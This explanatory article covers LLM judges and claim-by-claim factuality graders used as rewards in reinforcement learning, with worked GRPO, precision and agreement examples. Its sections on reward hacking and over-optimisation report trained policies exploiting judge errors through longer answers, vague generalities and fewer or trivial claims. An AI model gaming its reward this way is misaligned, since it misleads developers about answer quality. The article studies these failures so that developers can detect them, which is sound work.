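# Factuality judges and LLM graders as rewards in reinforcement learning: reliability, bias and over-optimisation

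## What a judge model does in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. Each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A short program can score the answer to a school maths problem by comparing it with the known result, or score a piece of code by running it against a set of tests. Nobody knows how to write such a program for a biography, an essay or a piece of medical advice, so developers can have a second language model, called the judge, score these answers.

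Metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text work badly on open-ended questions, and human raters are slow and expensive. The usual compromise has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those choices, which then scores everything the policy writes. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this still takes tens of thousands of human labels, and sets out to do without most of them.

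### From written principles to model graders

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wrote about ten principles in plain English. They showed a language model a harmful request, two candidate answers and one of the principles, and asked it, as a multiple-choice question, which answer fitted the principle better. The model's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled answers for helpfulness. A preference model trained on both sets of labels then provided the reward, so the judging model affected the policy only indirectly. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm.

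Six months later Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested language models as judges of chat answers in general. They used 80 multi-turn questions and votes from a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Their aim was to rank finished chatbots. Using such verdicts as rewards is much more demanding, for reasons given below.

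*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company used a judge model to train specialist models for separate domains, which it then merged. Rule-based checks and test cases scored the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with a "generative reward model", a language model that evaluates the policy's work using rubrics. The policy itself fills this role, so one network writes the answers and grades them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. By DeepSeek's own assessment, the resulting scoring is highly robust and needed only a small set of human annotations. However, because the policy and the judge share their weights, they may well miss the same errors.

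### One training step

DeepSeek trained those specialists with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network about as large as the policy to estimate how well an average answer would score. GRPO makes that estimate from the policy's own answers. A GRPO training step works as follows.

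1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; other teams use as few as 8.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. Each score becomes an advantage, a measure of how far the answer stands above or below its group.
4. The procedure raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

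The advantage of answer *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a judge scores four answers, A to D, on a scale from 0 to 9 and gives them 9, 7, 4 and 4. The mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 4 and 4, which average 4.5, so the standard deviation is 2.12. The table shows the four advantages next to those that result if the judge mistakenly gives answer D a 9 as well.

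| Answer | Correct score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage with one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.41 | 9 | +0.86 |
| B | 7 | +0.47 | 7 | −0.12 |
| C | 4 | −0.94 | 4 | −1.59 |
| D | 4 | −0.94 | 9 | +0.86 |

The error promotes D and also pushes the decent answer B below the average, so the step now makes B less likely. If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, it does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. Error damages training when it differs between answers to the same prompt.

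Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With a judge that only accepts or rejects, if four of eight answers are accepted, each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1. If only one is accepted, it gets 2.65. If the prompt is too hard for the policy and that one acceptance is a mistake, training reinforces the mistake most strongly. When the judge gives all answers the same score, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* would turn answer A's 1.41 into 1.22.

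Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far a training step can move the policy. The procedure clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive for very large changes. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. *OR Else* cites work showing that GRPO's standard objective can favour longer answers even if the judge does not. Longer answers during training therefore don't prove on their own that the judge favours length.

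In this basic form, all tokens of an answer share one advantage. A biography with nine true sentences and one invented one gets a single score, and if that score is above average, training makes the invented sentence more likely along with the true ones.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge reads one answer and returns one score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9, then used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. This separates answers that would otherwise tie. A pairwise judge sees two answers and picks the better one, and an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. Comparisons can reveal differences that separate scores miss, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of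 the group's size. Eight answers need 8 scores or at least 28 comparisons, and Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

Other judges break the task into parts. A rubric judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, which are often weighted. A claim-by-claim judge extracts the statements in an answer and checks whether evidence supports each one.

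Judges also differ in whether they are given a known correct answer (reference-based) or have to rely on their own knowledge (reference-free). Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, and counted how often it passed a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when told to reason first, and in 3 when given a reference solution. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model are weak evidence for the exact rates. A more telling result is that GPT-4 misjudged an elementary problem it had solved when asked directly, because the answers it was judging misled it. A reference need not determine the whole verdict, though. The judge prompt in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes one only as context and tells the judge to evaluate the entire response.

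A developer can prompt an existing model to judge or train one for the purpose. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring how closely each judge's verdicts matched those of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Qwen3-14B, answering without written reasoning, scored 0.42 when only prompted and 0.88 after training on the larger model's scores. Because the standard was another model's verdicts, these figures do not measure how accurate the judge was.

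Trained judges include the older scalar reward models, which output only a number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compared two of these with a prompted language model of the same size, using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy started at 22.4 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Training raised its score to 25.4 and 26.4 with the scalar models, and to 32.7 with the prompted judge. Arena-Hard is also scored by a language model, so part of the prompted judge's advantage could come from preferences it shares with the benchmark's judge.

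Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens reached an agreement of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for judges that stopped after about 43. The longer reasoning takes more computing power, because the judge must reason separately about every answer in every group. The team set aside as many machines for the judge as for training the policy.

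### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that accepts or rejects can fail in two ways. A false positive is a bad answer or claim that it accepts, and a false negative is a good one that it rejects. Take an invented batch of 100 claims that a careful person has already checked:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsupported claims | 6 | 14 | 20 |

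The judge agrees with the person on 86 of 100 claims. It rejects 8 of the 80 supported claims, a false-negative rate of 10%, and accepts 6 of the 20 unsupported claims, a false-positive rate of 30%. The high false-positive rate has little effect on overall agreement because so few of the claims are unsupported. A judge that accepted every claim would still reach 80% agreement, with a false-positive rate of 100%.

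For judges that give graded scores, both rates depend on the cutoff score for accepting an answer. The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If three correct answers score 9, 7 and 5 and two wrong ones score 6 and 3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC computed over many prompts together can be high just because the judge gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones. Telling easy prompts from hard ones does not help in training with GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt.

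### Why a tolerable error becomes a target

In evaluation, the answers stay fixed and an occasional grading mistake shifts an average slightly, but in training the answers change in response to the grades. Suppose that the 14 unsupported claims the judge caught in the table were wrong dates and names, and the 6 it missed were vague generalities. Each training step makes wrong dates rarer and vague generalities more common. After enough steps, nearly all the unsupported claims are vague generalities, and the false-positive rate has climbed from 30% towards 100% even though the judge hasn't changed. This can happen without the policy intending to cheat, because it sometimes produces an overrated answer by chance and the reward then reinforces it.

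A test on a fixed set of answers can badly overstate how safe a judge is to train against. Policies trained on scores from the Qwen3-14B judge that reached 0.88 agreement came to earn close to full marks from it, while gpt-oss-120b, the model it had learned to imitate, gave them lower scores. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes the same problem at the Chinese company MiniMax. The company varied the lengths of the answers in its judge's training data, added adversarial examples and checked the judge offline for a preference for long answers, but the preference often still appeared once reinforcement learning began. MiniMax therefore watched for it during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy started lengthening its answers to gain reward.

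This behaviour is called reward hacking. The policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for several mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting any quality that the score leaves out. The last can happen even when every verdict is right. *FAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, tried a reward based on a judge's verdicts on the individual steps of a solution. The policy learned to write down only the steps it was very confident about. Its results improved at first and then stalled. A reward for the share of true claims in an answer encourages the same behaviour, because a policy can raise that share by making fewer claims.

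Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher judge score still means a better answer. The judge's score keeps rising after that point, so detecting it requires a held-out measure of quality that never feeds into the reward, such as a stronger judge, human labels or exact answers. *DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty as the standard protection against over-optimising a reward model. It also notes that an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed, and tests retraining the reward model during training on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% of older data.

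## How a factuality judge scores an answer

A claim-by-claim judge is usually a chain of model calls, a procedure called decompose-then-verify. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) describes its parts as a decomposer that turns each sentence into claims, a retriever that looks up evidence for each claim, and a verifier that labels the claim using that evidence. A formula then combines the labels into one score for the answer.

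Suppose a user asks who Ada Brenner was, and the policy writes three sentences about her. (Brenner and her bridge are invented.)

> Ada Brenner was a Swiss engineer born in Basel in 1901. She designed the Varen Bridge, which opened in 1938. Her work is still admired, and she later taught in Zurich.

The judge can search the web and has an encyclopedia entry on Brenner. The entry describes Brenner as a Swiss engineer, born in Basel in 1904, who designed the Varen Bridge, and gives 1938 as the year the bridge opened.

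### Three sentences, seven claims

A program splits the answer into sentences. A language model then extracts the separate facts from each sentence and rewrites them so each makes sense on its own, replacing "she" with "Ada Brenner". The model leaves out "her work is still admired" because no evidence could prove or disprove it. The verifier checks each of the seven remaining claims twice, once against the entry and once against search results.

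| Sentence | Claim | Encyclopedia entry | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Brenner was Swiss. | Supported | Supported |
| 1 | Ada Brenner was an engineer. | Supported | Supported |
| 1 | Ada Brenner was born in Basel. | Supported | Supported |
| 1 | Ada Brenner was born in 1901. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| 2 | Ada Brenner designed the Varen Bridge. | Supported | Supported |
| 2 | The Varen Bridge opened in 1938. | Supported | Supported |
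| 3 | Ada Brenner taught in Zurich. | Not enough information | Supported |

The rewriting must not change what a sentence means. The pipeline in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) preserves negation, quantities, dates and expressions of possibility, because dropping a "not" or "may" changes the claim. Its extractor also isn't given the evidence, so the evidence can't influence how it words the claims.

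The two right-hand columns measure different things. A check against the entry shows whether one document supports a claim, so a false claim can pass if the document is wrong. This check suits a summary, which should contain nothing beyond its source. A web search comes closer to testing whether the claim is true, but the result depends on what the search engine returns. The claim about Brenner's teaching post fails against the entry, which doesn't mention the post, but passes against the web.

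*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) labels a claim "refuted" when the evidence is sufficient to disprove it, and "not enough information" when the evidence neither proves nor disproves it. Many pipelines, including the one Magomere and colleagues use, merge the two labels into "not supported". The policy then receives the same penalty for a wrong birth year as for a true but poorly documented teaching post, which pushes it towards facts that the evidence source covers.

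### From verdicts to a number

Factual precision is *S*/*T*, where *T* is the number of claims extracted from an answer and *S* is the number of those claims that the evidence supports. The Brenner biography scores 5/7, or 0.71, against the entry and 6/7, or 0.86, against the web.

Precision again rewards making fewer claims, since the answer "Ada Brenner was an engineer" scores a perfect 1. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) raised the precision of biographies written by Gemini-2.5-Flash from 0.72 to about 0.90 by discarding half of the claims. They had the model answer the same prompts several more times and dropped the claims that recurred least consistently.

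A measure of recall would normally offset this, but nobody has a complete list of the facts that a biography should contain. The usual substitute is a budget *K*, the number of supported claims that the developer considers enough:

Recall at *K* = min(1, *S*/*K*)

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall at *K* / (precision + recall at *K*), or 0 if *S* = 0.

With *K* = 10, the biography has a recall of 0.5 against the entry and an F1@10 of 0.59. The one-claim answer's score falls from 1 to 0.18.

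When *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*). Adding a claim that has probability *p* of passing then raises the expected score if *p* is greater than *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current F1@*K*. For the biography that threshold is 5/17, or 29%, whereas under precision alone it is the current precision, 71%. F1@*K* can therefore reward claims that are more likely to fail than to pass while *S* is below *K*. Once *S* reaches *K*, the threshold rises to roughly the answer's precision. The policy therefore has more reason to guess when *K* is large and to keep its answers short when *K* is small.

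### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) made this kind of scoring standard. It split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and defined precision as the share of these facts that a given source supports, rather than the share that are true. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. An automated version estimated such scores with an error below 2%, and the team used it to score 6,500 texts that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. However, that error is for a model's average score, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. A reward depends on the reliability of each answer's score, and the average error is a poor guide to it.

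SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) added instructions to FActScore's extraction prompt, added a separate step that rewrites each claim to stand alone, and replaced the fixed source with web search. Its developers also introduced F1@*K*. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reproduced a configuration of SAFE in which a language model writes five search queries per claim, refining them as it goes, and collects the top three results for each query.

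VeriScore, published by Song and colleagues in the same year, extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence. A single prompt gives the model a sentence, along with the three before it and the one after it. The model returns either a list of self-contained claims or a note that the sentence has no verifiable claim.

None of the three reliably rewards relevance. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists equal weighting of facts as one of FActScore's basic assumptions. SAFE discards claims unrelated to the question but counts the rest equally, and VeriScore selects claims for verifiability, not relevance. The fact that Brenner was Swiss counts as much as the fact that she designed the Varen Bridge, so a policy can raise its score by adding true but trivial claims.

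### Errors in extraction

If the extractor misses a false statement, the verifier never checks it and the statement doesn't lower the answer's score. Bouchard and colleagues looked for such omissions by reading 410 claims that Gemini-2.5-Flash had extracted from 15 answers. They found that 409 of the claims were faithful to the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the extractor had missed 3 others. The result is encouraging, but the answers were biographies and descriptions of subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, where most sentences state plain facts.

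Metropolitansky and Larson tested extractors on more varied material, Microsoft Copilot's answers to a wide range of questions. They had a model break each sentence into pieces of information, mark which were verifiable, and check which ones the extracted claims covered. VeriScore's extractor captured 56% of the verifiable pieces and left out 97% of the unverifiable ones, while SAFE's captured 87% and left out only 26%. Their own method, Claimify, captured 88% and left out 89%, partly by discarding sentences whose meaning the context can't resolve (up to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model). Discarding them is prudent when checking a finished text, but in training it means that a policy isn't penalised for ambiguous sentences.

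*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* reports that 1.1% of extracted claims were unusable, and that over 90% of these came from SAFE and one other extractor, DnD. This is probably partly because neither has instructions for sentences without factual content.

Missing context is harder to spot because a claim can look complete without it. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, argues for government regulation, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may find that he opposes regulating healthcare, and the verifier would then reject a claim that correctly reports the podcast. To measure such losses, they compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version with all its context restored. The two verdicts differed for roughly one claim in eight with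 every extractor, far more than the 13 in 410 that Bouchard and colleagues found by reading, though the texts were also different.

Medical advice raises a related difficulty because much of it is conditional. The annotation guide for *MedScore* (2025), a factuality metric for medical answers, includes a sentence reassuring a patient that a cast is enough for most fractures of the scaphoid, a wrist bone. An extractor turned this sentence into the claim that a scaphoid fracture can occur. A judge would mark that claim as true without checking whether a cast is enough for most of these fractures.

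Extractors also differ in how finely they split an answer into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, a claim about California's ban on plastic bags also yields the claim that California exists. Trivially true claims like this one inflate precision. If an extractor added "Ada Brenner was a person" and "the Varen Bridge is a bridge" to the seven claims in the table, precision against the entry would rise from 0.71 to 0.78 even though the answer had not changed.

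Magomere and colleagues measured how over-splitting affects accuracy, using macro-F1 averaged over six test sets. Macro-F1 weights performance on supported and unsupported texts equally. FActScore's prompt produced about 23 claims per text and scored 65.5, while VeriScore's produced about 8 and scored 69.8. An 8-billion-parameter extractor they trained, partly with GRPO, also produced about 8 and scored 71.8. The reward combined the accuracy of the verifier's final verdict with a checklist for the quality of the claims. When they left out both the checklist and the initial training on worked examples, the extractor learned to split less, and its score on FELM, a set of questions unlike its training data, fell from 68.6 to 64.9.

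### Errors in evidence and verdicts

Splitting too little can also cause errors. If the extractor had kept the first sentence of the biography whole, a verifier that found "Swiss engineer" and "Basel" in the entry might have accepted the claim without checking the year. This is the shortcut that He and colleagues describe, in which a model declares a claim supported after checking only part of it. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, an earlier method called DyDecomp split texts into fewer than two claims on average. Its pipeline recognised 94% of the supported long Copilot answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

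Evidence can also concern the wrong person. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence that calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the extractor shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may return a John Miller who designs buildings. The verifier then marks the claim as supported, using evidence about a different man. The same could happen with the teaching post in Zurich if the search finds another Ada Brenner. A count of correct verdicts would miss the error, since the verdict happens to be right.

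In other cases the evidence is spread over several passages. The entry implies that Brenner turned 34 in the year the Varen Bridge opened. A judge that checks one passage at a time may find her birth year in one and the bridge's opening date in another, and reject the claim both times. The pipeline in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* first scans overlapping passages for evidence for or against a claim, then rechecks the claim against the full text, using the earlier findings only as hints. This helps with scattered evidence, but not with true claims that the source never mentions.

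### Scoring whole sentences instead

A judge could skip extraction and give each sentence a single verdict. It would then reject the biography's whole first sentence, including three correct details, because one year is wrong. It would also reject the third sentence, because the entry doesn't mention Zurich. The biography would score 1/3 against the entry instead of 5/7.

Bouchard and colleagues found a gap of similar size in real answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded its own biographies and marked 72% of the claims as correct but only 46% of the sentences. For biographies by GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 65% and 35%. Part of the gap arises because the team removed subjective claims before grading but kept every sentence.

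Graders also agreed more often on claims than on sentences. GPT-4o regraded samples of claims and sentences from four models, and its verdicts matched those of Gemini-2.5-Flash on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences. The difference is probably due to sentences that mix true and false details, because a grader has to decide how much one false detail matters. Both graders are language models, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

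A pipeline can also derive sentence verdicts from claim verdicts. Magomere and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if all its claims are. The verifier from the earlier table of 100 claims rejects 10% of supported claims and accepts 30% of unsupported ones. If its errors are independent, a fully supported sentence with four claims passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and a sentence with one unsupported claim among four passes 22% of the time (0.9³ × 0.3). For these sentences, the rule accepts fewer bad units than claim-by-claim scoring (22% rather than 30%) but wrongly rejects about a third of the good ones, rather than 10%.

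Judging whole sentences preserves their conditions and qualifications, and it takes fewer checks than judging each claim separately. Bouchard and colleagues counted about five claims per sentence. At SAFE's five searches per claim, an answer with 25 claims needs 125 searches, and a GRPO group of eight such answers needs 1,000 for a single prompt. Training on claim verdicts became practical only with faster versions of VeriScore, described below.

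### Trained verifiers

The verifier in these pipelines is often a prompted general-purpose model, but several teams have trained specialised ones. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, built FenCE, which writes a short critique of each claim along with its score. They trained it on public collections of factuality verdicts, which they expanded with critiques and with source documents from various tools. The expansion raised FenCE's accuracy by 2.9% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools several fact-checking datasets.

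Xie and colleagues then used FenCE to produce training data for two Llama chat models. FenCE revised candidate answers without introducing lesser-known facts and scored them, and the chat models learned to prefer the revisions with high scores. Their factuality rates on FActScore improved by 16.9% and 14.5%. FActScore does not measure recall, so the answers may also have become less informative.

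Veri-R1, a system from He and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train models of about 3 billion parameters to search for evidence as well as judge it. The model gets a claim, makes up to three searches in a fixed collection of texts, and returns a label with the passages it relied on. The training claims come from two fact-checking datasets with known labels and evidence. The team kept only the roughly 70% of examples on which GPT-4o got both exactly right when given the evidence, so ambiguous claims are probably rare among them.

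After Veri-R1 training, Qwen2.5-3B got both the label and the evidence right for 49% of claims in FEVER, a dataset not used in the training. It had managed 19% before, and GPT-4o reached 41%. Label accuracy alone improved less, from 63% to 70%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. On HOVER, where a claim takes several steps to check and guessing would get half the labels right, label accuracy rose from 62% to 64%. Since a policy's reward depends on the label, the gains in label accuracy are the better guide to what Veri-R1 would add as a training judge. The trained model still had difficulty with refuted claims on FEVEROUS, one of the two training datasets, where it got both label and evidence right for 11% of them, compared with 30% of supported claims.

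He and colleagues make the reward for a correct "supported" or "refuted" label depend on the evidence the model cites, to discourage it from checking only part of a claim. The model gets the full reward for citing all the relevant passages, half for citing more than half of them, and otherwise nothing. When they removed this condition, the Qwen model began to cite complete evidence much less often after about 60 training steps.

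*Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RL4HS, a model that checks an answer against its source text without splitting the answer into claims. The model reasons about the two texts, then lists the stretches of the answer that the source does not support. Su and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers and descriptions of data in which people had marked the unsupported stretches. The reward is an F1 score for the overlap, in characters, between the model's marks and the human ones. If neither marked anything, the reward is 1, the maximum.

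With standard GRPO, this reward pushed the model towards marking nothing. An empty list earns full marks on a clean answer, one with no unsupported text. On a flawed answer, the model has to mark the exact unsupported text, and small errors reduce the reward sharply. Lowering the reward for correct empty lists doesn't help, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantages for all clean answers after that division. Recall, the share of unsupported text that the model finds, rose from 47% to 51%, while precision fell from 65% to 63%.

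The finished 7-billion-parameter detector reached an average F1 of 55.9. The same base model scored 50.1 after supervised training on the same data, and OpenAI's much larger o3, with only a prompt, scored 51.2. Training on human marks helps, but the detector still misses almost half of the unsupported text.

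## How far factuality judges agree with people

Developers usually test a factuality judge by having people label some of the claims it has judged and counting how often their labels match its verdicts. This raw agreement can be very high even for a judge that would be nearly useless as a source of reward, because most claims in an ordinary answer are supported.

The table compares two invented judges. Judge A checked the earlier batch of 100 claims, 20 of which were unsupported, and Judge B checked a batch of 100 with 5 unsupported.

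| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 72 of 80 | 93 of 95 |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 14 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Macro F1 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Judge B has the higher raw agreement even though it let through four of the five unsupported claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

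κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each gave "supported" verdicts at their actual rates but to randomly chosen claims. In Judge B's batch, the person accepts 95% of the claims and the judge accepts 97%, so *p*ₑ is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.923. The observed agreement of 0.94 is only slightly higher. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with more than two raters or with missing labels.

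F1 treats the human labels as correct. For unsupported claims, it is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's rejections that people confirm) and recall (the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects). Judge B's F1 is 0.97 on supported claims and 0.25 on unsupported ones. Macro F1 is the average of the two. Weighted F1 weights each class by its number of claims, so Judge B scores 0.93 despite its low F1 on unsupported claims.

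In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a paper on when language models should use tools such as web search, three annotators reviewed a judge's verdicts on the claims in 100 responses and marked whether they agreed. They agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts, but the third annotator's agreement with the other two was close to what would be expected by chance. The paper treats the exercise as a limited check. Showing people a verdict and asking whether they agree also makes it easy to approve the verdict without checking it carefully.

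Kappa can be high because the sample is easy. *CAAFC* (2026), which presents an automated fact-checker, reports a kappa of 0.946 between the majority vote of three postgraduate volunteers and the unanimous labels of several language models. Claims on which all the models agree are probably clearer than average.

### Judging from the same evidence

Judges agree most with people when both read the same short passage. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models support clinical claims with quotations, two annotators labelled 70 claim-quote pairs as fully supported, partially supported or neither. The judge, deepseek-v4-flash, had a kappa of 0.86 with the first annotator and 0.81 with the second, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. Its labels differed from the first annotator's on 6 pairs and from the second's on 8, and were stricter every time.

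Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, found similar consistency among people. Their benchmark contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims using the passage behind the original label, and all three labels matched on 94% of them. The six language models tested did worse when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so overall accuracy mostly reflects the easier, supplementary claims.

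Long documents leave judges more room for error, and agreement with people varies by judge. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long documents, compared several judges with human labels of factual consistency. GPT-5.4 matched 91% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.77, while the best judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, had a kappa of 0.88. Putting several items into one prompt lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's kappa by 0.05. If developers validate a judge on single claims but batch claims during training to save money, the judge may therefore agree with people somewhat less in training than it did in validation.

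In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, a search system that answers questions by citing YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 claims and gave three judges each claim with the cited video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. The researchers then compared the judges with the annotators on 102 claims labelled by the first annotator, including those 49, and 101 other claims labelled by the second.

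| Judge | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 | Annotator 2's 55 supported claims: rejected | Annotator 2's 46 unsupported claims: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 95.0% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 90.1% | 3 | 7 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with the first annotator about equally often, but GPT-5.2 erred more often by rejecting claims and Grok by accepting them. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted and accepted 6 that the annotator rejected. Grok rejected 6 and accepted 14. A policy trained against GPT-5.2 would lose reward for some sound claims, while one trained against Grok would have more opportunities to earn reward for unsupported claims. Across the whole collection, the share of claims rated unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% depending on the judge.

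The samples contained about equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected. Balancing gives the annotators enough rejected claims to check, but it can hide a high false-positive rate. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 claims and rejects 500, of which 450 are unsupported. If 3% of the 9,500 accepted claims are also unsupported, the judge has missed 285 of 735 unsupported claims, or 39%. A balanced sample with 50 accepted claims would contain one or two of those misses on average, and about one such sample in five would contain none.

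Those judges are large commercial models, whereas training judges are often much smaller. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested five open models on single sentences. An annotator who couldn't see the models' verdicts checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries, drawn from four benchmarks. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B on as many as 29%. Only one person checked the sentences, so some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

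### Judging when the evidence has to be found

Agreement drops when people and judges must decide what counts as evidence. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models answer questions about politics and current events. Specialists with fact-checking experience used outside sources to label about 300 claims from such answers as true or false, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The instructions told them to reserve "false" for clear contradictions backed by evidence and to label ambiguous claims "true". Even so, agreement among the specialists (alpha) was only 0.39 on these claims, and 0.47 on an earlier set used to develop the judge. Experts reached an alpha of 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, which sounds more subjective.

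Most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and two experts can read the same evidence and disagree on whether it establishes "most".

The judge, an agent that combines GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and can search the web, scored a macro F1 of 0.69 against the settled labels. Its average recall and overall accuracy imply that it rejected roughly a quarter of the supported claims and accepted roughly a quarter of the unsupported ones. Because supported claims were about four times as common, it wrongly rejected far more claims than it wrongly accepted. Wilde and colleagues therefore describe the judge as more reliable when it confirms a claim than when it calls one false.

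OpenAI has used a grader with web access to measure errors in ChatGPT's answers. The *GPT-5* system card, from August 2025, reports 75% agreement between this grader and people who independently assessed the same claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. On ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. If people dispute about a quarter of the grader's verdicts on such traffic, the 4.5% is uncertain as an absolute error rate. The difference between the two models is more reliable, provided the grader's mistakes affect both about equally.

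A judge that agrees with people on one set of claims may not agree with them on another. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with annotators on ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on altered ones. This matters in reinforcement learning because the claims a judge grades change throughout training.

### The ceiling when people disagree

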